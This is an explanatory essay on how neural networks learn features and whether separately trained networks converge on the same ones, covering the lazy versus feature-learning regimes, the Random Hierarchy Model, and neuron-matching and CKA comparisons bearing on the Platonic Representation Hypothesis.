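Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, each with an activation of about 1. The network multiplies each activation by +1 or −1, adds the results, and divides the sum by 100, the square root of the number of neurons. To raise the output by 1, training only has to move every activation by 0.01 in the helpful direction, since 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. Each neuron still responds to inputs almost exactly as it did before training. In this situation, which researchers call the lazy regime, the network behaves much like a linear model whose features came from its random starting weights.

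If the network divides the sum by 10,000 instead, each activation has to change by 1, as much as the activation itself. The neurons then have to respond to different things, and the network is in the feature-learning regime. A network can fit its training data in either regime, so a theory of feature learning has to explain how a network benefits from changing its features and which features it ends up with.

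### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, study a network simple enough to solve exactly. It receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, so its predictions are

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

A single matrix could make the same predictions, so the hidden layer doesn't let the network represent anything new. But it does change the order in which the network learns. Here is a variant of the paper's example:

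| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into patterns that each link some items with some properties. The strength of each pattern is its singular value, s. The strongest pattern applies equally to all four items, the next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

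If the weights start out small, so that each pattern has an initial strength of ε in the network, the time it takes to learn a pattern is about

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate. Without the hidden layer, the time is τ × ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the times are:

| Pattern | Singular value | With hidden layer | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
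| All items alike | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The hidden layer matters because each of the two matrices learns a pattern faster the more strongly the other already carries it, so strong patterns grow faster than weak ones. Word2vec learns its eigenvectors one at a time for much the same reason.

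Learning in this order produces temporary mistakes. A network that had fully learned the two broad patterns but not yet the difference between canary and salmon would give both animals a value of 0.5 for flying. Learning the last pattern then raises the canary's value to 1 and lowers the salmon's to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, even though nobody taught them this. They prove that a network without the hidden layer never makes this kind of mistake.

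They also show that when data comes from a branching process, in which properties pass down a family tree and occasionally mutate, broader categories have larger singular values. But this order depends on the data. If the groups at a finer level are different enough to be negatively correlated, that level can have the larger singular values, and the network then learns it sooner.

Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose a category consists of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties, in a world of N_o items and N_f properties. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

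C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f),

where SNR measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside. The network learns the category only if C is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. One with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71 and disappears into the noise. This is one reason to expect learned features to match some human concepts. Dogs share many properties, whereas things that are red and cannot swim share few others, and people don't have a word for them either.

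Like Nava and Wyart's result for word counts, the theory explains a hierarchy of features but not a hierarchy of layers, because all these distinctions form in the same hidden layer. It also determines that layer's activations only up to a rotation, so a single neuron will usually mix several distinctions. The network is also linear, and although its learning resembles that of an older nonlinear network trained on animals and plants, Saxe and colleagues make that comparison by eye, from plots of how the items move apart.

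### A language of random rules

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, study a task on which several layers do help. They generate artificial data with the Random Hierarchy Model, which expands a class label, level by level, into a string of symbols. Similarly, "car" might expand into windows above wheels, and each wheel into curves.

In a version with 8 classes, 3 levels and 8 symbols at each level, each label can turn into any of 4 pairs of symbols. Each of those symbols can turn into any of 4 pairs at the next level, and after three expansions the label has become a string of 8 symbols. The researchers pick the rules at random and then keep them fixed, and no pair can come from two different symbols. The network is trained only on the final strings and their labels, not on the symbols in between.

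Generating one string takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among 4 rules, so with 8 classes there are 8 × 4⁷ = 131,072 possible strings. In general, there are n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)) possible strings, where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of rules per symbol, s the number of symbols each rule produces, and d the length of the string.

A network could learn the task by working out which pairs are synonyms, meaning that they come from the same hidden symbol. Suppose one hidden symbol can turn into ab, cf, dd or gh. If the network replaces any of these pairs with the same single symbol, and does the same for every other group of synonyms, the string shrinks from 8 symbols to 4. Repeating this process twice more gives the label.

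The network can find synonyms from the labels because the random rules make each hidden symbol more common in some classes than in others. For example, 18% of the strings that start with ab might belong to the first class, instead of the 12.5% expected if the pair carried no information. The percentage must then also be 18% for cf, dd and gh, because the label affects the pair only through the hidden symbol. Pairs from another symbol will usually have a different percentage.

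These differences are visible only with enough examples. For a given class, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to choose the rules that lead to the first pair, and 32 possible pairs, so each pair arises in 2 ways on average, give or take about 1.4. This variation between pairs is the signal. With 512 training examples, each of the 256 combinations of a class and a first pair appears about twice, again give or take 1.4, by chance. The signal is hard to distinguish from this chance variation with fewer examples, and becomes clear with many more.

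In general, the two are equal at

P* = n_c × m^L,

where L is the number of levels. The derivation assumes many classes and many rules, so with 4 rules the figure of 512 is only an order of magnitude. How it grows matters more:

| Levels | Length of string | Possible strings | P* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 128 |
| 3 | 8 | 131,072 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.6 billion | 2,048 |

### What trained networks do with it

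Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the data had levels. Over a wide range of settings, the test error stayed high until the number of training examples approached P* and then fell sharply. Deep networks without convolutional structure gave similar results. Two-layer networks trained on two-level data needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings.

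Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the structure of the data. So having many layers isn't enough on this task, and changing its features lets the network learn from far fewer examples.

As a control, the researchers built a version of the data with the same kind of hierarchy but no correlation between pairs and labels. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. So a hierarchy in the data doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The low-level parts also have to correlate with the label on their own.

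To see whether the networks had learned the synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced all the pairs in a string with random synonyms and measured how much a layer's activations changed. They divided this change by the typical difference between two unrelated strings:

sensitivity = average ‖f(x) − f(x with synonyms swapped)‖² / average ‖f(x) − f(y)‖².

A sensitivity of 1 means that swapping synonymous pairs changes the layer's output as much as switching to another string, and 0 means the swap has no effect. In the second layer, sensitivity fell as the training set grew. When the researchers plotted it against the number of examples divided by P*, the curves for different versions of the data coincided.

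They also examined one network layer by layer, using data with 3 levels and 8 rules per symbol, for which P* is 4,096. From the second layer on, the network ignored swaps at the lowest level of the data. From the third layer on, it also ignored swaps one level up, and so on. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that layers can match levels, because the researchers know the data's true hierarchy. It is also stronger than a successful probe in one respect, because it shows which information the network has discarded.

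However, the measure uses the whole layer and would give the same value if the activations were rotated, so it doesn't show that any neuron, or even any direction, stands for one hidden symbol.

Real data don't use all their rules equally often. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, let some rules at one level be much rarer than others. If that is the lowest level, learning a rule with probability f takes about n_c × m^(L−1) / f examples. In the version with 8 classes, this is 128 / f, or 512 examples for a rule used a quarter of the time and 12,800 for one used 1% of the time. As the number of examples grows, the network learns rarer rules and its error falls gradually.

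The same paper covers networks that predict the last symbol of a string from the others, as language models do. These networks can find synonyms without labels, because pairs also correlate with the last symbol. With more data, they learn the rules for the last few symbols first, then those for progressively longer stretches. Saxe and colleagues' network learns in nearly the opposite order, starting with the broadest categories. In the classification task, all levels become learnable at about the same number of examples. The order therefore depends on which correlations are easiest to detect in the task, and networks do not always learn simple features first.

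### Two proofs from 2026

The signal-and-noise argument shows when the information becomes available, but not that gradient descent will use it. Cagnetta and colleagues prove that gradient descent does use it in a two-layer network given a single pair and trained for one step. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove the same for a network with as many layers as the data has levels. The number of examples this network needs grows roughly as m^L, in line with the earlier estimate.

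Their training method is unusual. They train one layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the input, and train each layer to predict the label directly from the first group of symbols at its level. The nonlinear part of each layer consists of fixed random functions, so training a layer amounts to ordinary linear regression. Designing the network also requires knowing how many symbols each rule produces. The proof requires non-synonymous pairs to have noticeably different label probabilities, which Ren and colleagues show is likely for suitably random rules.

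The proof also shows what each layer learns. For a given pair, the layer outputs approximately the probability of each label, such as 18% for the first class and 9% for the second. Synonyms get the same list of probabilities, so the next layer can use the list in place of the hidden symbol. But no neuron in the layer corresponds to that symbol, because each output corresponds to a label. Ren and colleagues also note that, in general, nobody can recover the exact rules from strings and labels alone.

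Daniely (2026) proves a similar result for residual networks in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*. In his setting, each example has many labels. A photograph might be labeled "curved line", "wheel" and "car". The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and the others are easy functions of simpler labels. The training data doesn't mark which labels are simple, but the network can still learn them all efficiently, even when the hierarchy is very deep.

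This proof also assumes that the network is trained one block at a time, with part of each block left random. It requires several blocks for each level of the hierarchy. Once a block predicts "wheel" correctly, later blocks make that prediction more confident, until it is reliable enough to use in predicting "car". This gradual refinement resembles Greff and colleagues' account of real residual networks.

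In Daniely's model, the intermediate features have names because the training data includes labels for them. He acknowledges that in practice an example usually comes with only one of its labels, but argues that the internet provides labels of every degree of complexity, and that this may be part of why large models succeed. That is plausible for language models, but it doesn't explain why Zhou and colleagues' scene classifier developed neurons for lamps and beds without any object labels. Ren and colleagues' result is closer to that case, since their network gets only the final label.

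Neither proof covers the normal way of training deep networks, in which all the layers change at once. Ren and colleagues say that such guarantees are rare for networks with more than three layers, except in special cases such as the lazy regime or infinitely wide networks. They also don't prove that shallow networks need exponentially more examples than deep ones, which remains a conjecture.

### Feature learning without a hierarchy

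Another theory describes how a layer chooses its features without assuming anything about levels in the data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed it in 2024. It relies on the gradient of the network's output, ∇f(x), which lists how much the output would change if each input number increased slightly. The average gradient outer product is

G = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ over the training examples.

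Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers and the network computes the square of the first. The gradient is (2, 0) at (1, 5) and (−2, 0) at (−1, 5). These average to zero, even though the output depends on the first number. The outer product squares the first entry, so the opposite signs don't cancel, and G has a 4 for the first number and a 0 for the second. In general, G is large in the directions to which the output is sensitive.

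The proposal is that after training, each layer's weights W satisfy

WᵀW ≈ a constant × G,

or a power of G, where G now uses gradients with respect to that layer's inputs. WᵀW measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input. The formula therefore describes a layer that amplifies the directions that matter to the final output and shrinks the rest.

A version of this follows from the exact solution for Saxe and colleagues' linear network. If V contains the item patterns and A their current strengths, then W₁ᵀW₁ = VAVᵀ and G = VA²Vᵀ, so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of G. For nonlinear networks, the main evidence is that the two matrices turn out to be similar after training.

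Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used G to learn features with a kernel machine, a method that has no layers and predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. They fitted the kernel machine, calculated G, used it to make the important directions count more in the similarity measure, and repeated these steps. The method found much the same directions as a fully connected network. Feature learning in this sense requires neither a hierarchy nor backpropagation, the usual procedure for calculating how each weight affects the error.

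This works best when the answer depends on a few directions in the input. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that a network with one hidden layer can exploit such structure, so this structure doesn't explain why deep networks are needed. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the label depends on every symbol in the string, and no single stretching of the input makes the problem much easier. The formula could still describe each layer of a deep network trained on such data. But G for one layer depends on all the layers above it, which also change during training, so we can't use the formula to predict before training which features the network will learn.

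It also says nothing about single neurons because, like word2vec's loss, it is unaffected by any rotation R: (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW.

### Would the hidden variables have names?

In the Random Hierarchy Model, networks recover the hidden variables that generated the data, or something that serves the same purpose. If natural images come from variables such as wheels and windows, training might recover those too. But the theory doesn't require the variables to be things people have words for. For example, the hidden symbol that generates ab, cf, dd and gh is an arbitrary grouping.

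Such a feature could even look polysemantic. A neuron for this symbol has one meaning for the network, because the four pairs that activate it always have the same effect on the label. But the pairs have nothing visible in common, so someone who collected the inputs that most activate the neuron might conclude that it has four meanings. Unrelated top images are therefore weaker evidence against a single feature than they seem, although this doesn't show that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts represents a hidden variable of this kind.

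The evidence that natural data has this structure is indirect. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that a task like CIFAR-10 should need about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they assumed 3 levels and 5 to 15 rules per symbol because those values seemed reasonable, and nobody has measured either number. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports a more specific test. A theory based on the same kind of grammar predicts an abrupt transition in how diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, compose their output. Experiments with images and text confirmed this prediction.

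A network may not use a hierarchy even when the data has one. Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which the training data fit both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical rule. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers, the design behind current language models, consistently learned the hierarchical one. Both kinds of rule may also work on ImageNet, since BagNets do well on it using only small image patches.

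## Do separately trained networks form the same features?

If training recovers the hidden variables behind the data, networks that start from different random weights should end up with the same features. Olah and colleagues call this idea universality. If its strongest form is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to every model. A feature that appears in every training run probably reflects something in the data, the task or the training method, rather than an accident of one run.

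Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and a few other simple features in several architectures, and in networks trained on scenes instead of objects, but they call this evidence anecdotal. Larger comparisons need a way to measure whether two features are the same, and their results depend heavily on which measure researchers choose.

### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, changing only the random starting weights. Each copy correctly classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of ImageNet's validation images. For each neuron in the first copy, the researchers looked for the neuron in the same layer of the second copy whose activations correlated most with its own.

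| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is weak, since one neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Most neurons in the last three layers had no match even that strong, although the best-matched neurons in each layer were nearly identical.

A neuron without a match can still represent something that both networks have learned. One network might use six neurons for human faces and the other five, leaving one unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each neuron almost as well as the whole layer did. They conclude that the networks share small groups of dimensions but not the individual axes within them. In the third to fifth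 layers, even predictions from the whole layer were poor, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the features differed or the fitting had failed.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues ran a stricter test on language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They used 100 million tokens of text to compare the neurons in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different starting weights. Because each copy has thousands of neurons, a neuron's best match in another copy will correlate with it somewhat by chance. To correct for this, they randomly rotated the other copy's layers, found the best correlation again, and subtracted it from the original. For example, a neuron whose best correlations average 0.85 before rotation and 0.25 after would score 0.6.

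They called a neuron universal if this difference was above 0.5. Only 1.2% of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 4.2% in GPT-2 small, and 1.3% in Pythia-160M passed. The researchers had kept the architecture and training data the same to give neurons the best chance of matching.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One activates when the previous token contains a comma, and others activate on places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. For each of 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter alone and less strongly to words that begin with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating universal neurons significantly worsens the model's predictions. This shows that the predictions depend on these neurons, but not that each neuron has the effect its name suggests.

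These low percentages are for single neurons. Two copies of GPT-2 could have the same direction for a concept but spread it over different neurons, and this test would miss it. Comparing directions from sparse autoencoders is also difficult, because two autoencoders can learn different directions even when trained on the same model.

### Comparing whole layers

Another approach ignores neurons and compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, first measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each network. It then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. If X and Y contain the two layers' activations, with a row for each input and each neuron's average subtracted, the linear version is

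CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change its CKA with another layer. Suppose one network has a wheel neuron and a window neuron that are uncorrelated and vary equally, and a second network has the same two features rotated by 45 degrees. The CKA is 1, but no neuron in the second network correlates with "wheel" or "window" more strongly than 0.71. A high CKA is therefore evidence that two networks contain similar information in a similar arrangement, but not that their neurons are selective for the same things.

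Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could identify which layers correspond in networks with different starting weights. Networks trained on different datasets were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. This fits the idea that edges are useful for almost any collection of images, whereas more complex features depend on what the images show.

### A shared model of reality?

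In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that networks trained on different kinds of data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality that underlies what we perceive.

Huh and colleagues mainly measure how much the nearest neighbours in two models overlap. For each of 1,024 Wikipedia images, they find the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly. They then find the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to the image's caption, and count how many of those captions belong to the ten images. They report that language models that predict text better have more overlap with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other.

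They suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to more general models. They also offer a mathematical argument. As *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes it, the argument concerns an idealised learner whose dot products converge to the PMI of events in the world, much as word2vec's do for words. The same paper proves that if images and text depict one world, and the training pairs for each link the same states of that world, then the image and text models learn the same representation up to a rotation. Even under these ideal conditions, their individual neurons could differ.

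*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores between networks can rise with model size by chance. One such score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For two layers of independent random activations, each with d neurons and measured on n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.5, even though the layers have nothing in common. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs tends to be higher.

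As a control, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the analysis, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. This reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

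Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even this weaker claim, because 1,024 images are too few to test fine distinctions. If a collection contains only two cars, both models may pair them because nothing else is closer. In a much larger collection, the vision model might match a car to one in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one that names the same make.

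With 1,024 items, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's was 0.135, or about 1.4 neighbours, and with 15 million it fell to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models remained stable only when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items rather than the nearest ten. This suggests that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories.

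Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the reported trend continued in newer language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the new models' agreement with vision models less accurately than guessing their average for every model. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend does persist for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do. Koepke and colleagues also found that longer captions help, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Missing detail in the captions therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

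The remaining disagreement may not be mainly about fine detail. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues compared how vision models rank the distances between images with how language models rank the distances between the captions. Over the whole collection, vision and language models agreed 51% to 58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Within single classes, where only fine distinctions remain, the figure was 77% to 85%.

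*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the dispute by ranking the criteria for agreement from weak to strong. Full convergence is near the top and neighbour overlap is near the bottom, so the original evidence of neighbour overlap supports a much weaker claim than the hypothesis makes.

### A fur detector and a dog detector

Olah and colleagues also warn that two features can correlate without being the same, as a fur detector and a dog detector might. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 20 show other furry animals. A perfect fur detector is active on 120 photographs and a perfect dog detector on 100, so their correlation is 0.90. If 300 photographs showed other furry animals instead of 20, the correlation would be only 0.41.

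Shuffling the images can't reveal this problem, because the correlation between fur and dogs is real. The most direct control uses images that separate the two properties, such as images of cats, fur coats and hairless dogs. Olah and colleagues propose a more demanding test. Researchers would first establish what several features detect in each network, as they did for curves, and then check whether the same pattern of weights connects those features in every network.

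A similar problem affects comparisons of whole layers. Two nearly identical photographs will probably produce similar activations in any network, whatever it has learned. Gröger and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Cui and colleagues that statistically removes similarity that comes from the inputs. Researchers can also compare untrained networks as a control. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones had a CKA of 0.612. A CKA of 0.612 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training made the models more alike. The result also doesn't show that trained models agree only because of their architecture, since training may have replaced one kind of similarity with another.

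Researchers can also test whether two networks form similar features by connecting part of one to part of the other. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. The combined network performed well even when one network had learned from images of objects and the other from images of scenes. However, the trained connection may have converted the first network's features into a form the second could use, so the original features need not have been identical.

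*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a more specific transfer. For each word, the researchers found the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then used a subset of words to fit a rotation from the vectors of a text-only model to those of a model that handles both images and text. When they rotated a word's vector from the first model and added it to the second model's internal representation of one region of an image, the second model changed which object it reported there. This is good evidence that the two models use corresponding directions in similar ways, but weaker evidence about networks trained only on images, because the second model had also learned from text.

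### The same image from different features

Networks can also produce the same output from very different features. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that each generate a single image. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others were trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same images. The outputs matched, but only the evolved networks were well organised internally.

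Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network computes one thing in several unconnected pieces, and entangled if those pieces also affect things that should be independent. For example, a well-organised network that draws a face might use the same neurons for both eyes. A fractured and entangled one might compute each eye separately, and changing one eye might also distort the mouth. As *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out, two representations can be equivalent on the data researchers observe and still respond differently to an intervention.

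This is strong evidence that networks can behave identically without having identical features, but much weaker evidence about large models. A network that draws one image never has to reuse its eye neurons for a different face, whereas a classifier trained on a million photographs is under far more pressure to reuse features. If the argument from many tasks is right, that pressure makes networks more alike. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that fractured representations occur in deep learning generally, but the small networks can't establish how common they are in large ones.

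The experiment does expose a gap in the argument from universality. Li, Gurnee and their colleagues changed the starting weights, and other studies changed the architecture or the data, but nearly all of these networks learned by gradient descent. If gradient descent tends to produce certain features, those features could recur in every network without being the only or best way to represent the data.

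### From agreement to human concepts

Features that recur across training runs and pass these controls probably reflect a regularity in the data or the training method. People may not have a word for that regularity. For example, some of the faint patterns that adversarial attacks exploit seem to recur across networks, but nobody can name them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, that agreement between models doesn't establish what their representations are about. Two networks could each have a neuron that responds to dogs and, occasionally, to wolves. We couldn't tell from this agreement whether the neurons represent dogs and respond to wolves in error, or represent a broader category that includes both.

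Evidence about human concepts has to come from people, or at least from labels they supplied. Gurnee and colleagues checked universal neurons against labels such as parts of speech, but they looked mainly at those neurons, so it is hard to tell how much more often universal neurons have a clear meaning than other neurons do. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compares models with people more directly, and reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. But a person and a model can agree that two pictures are alike for different reasons, one because both show dogs and the other because both show fur.
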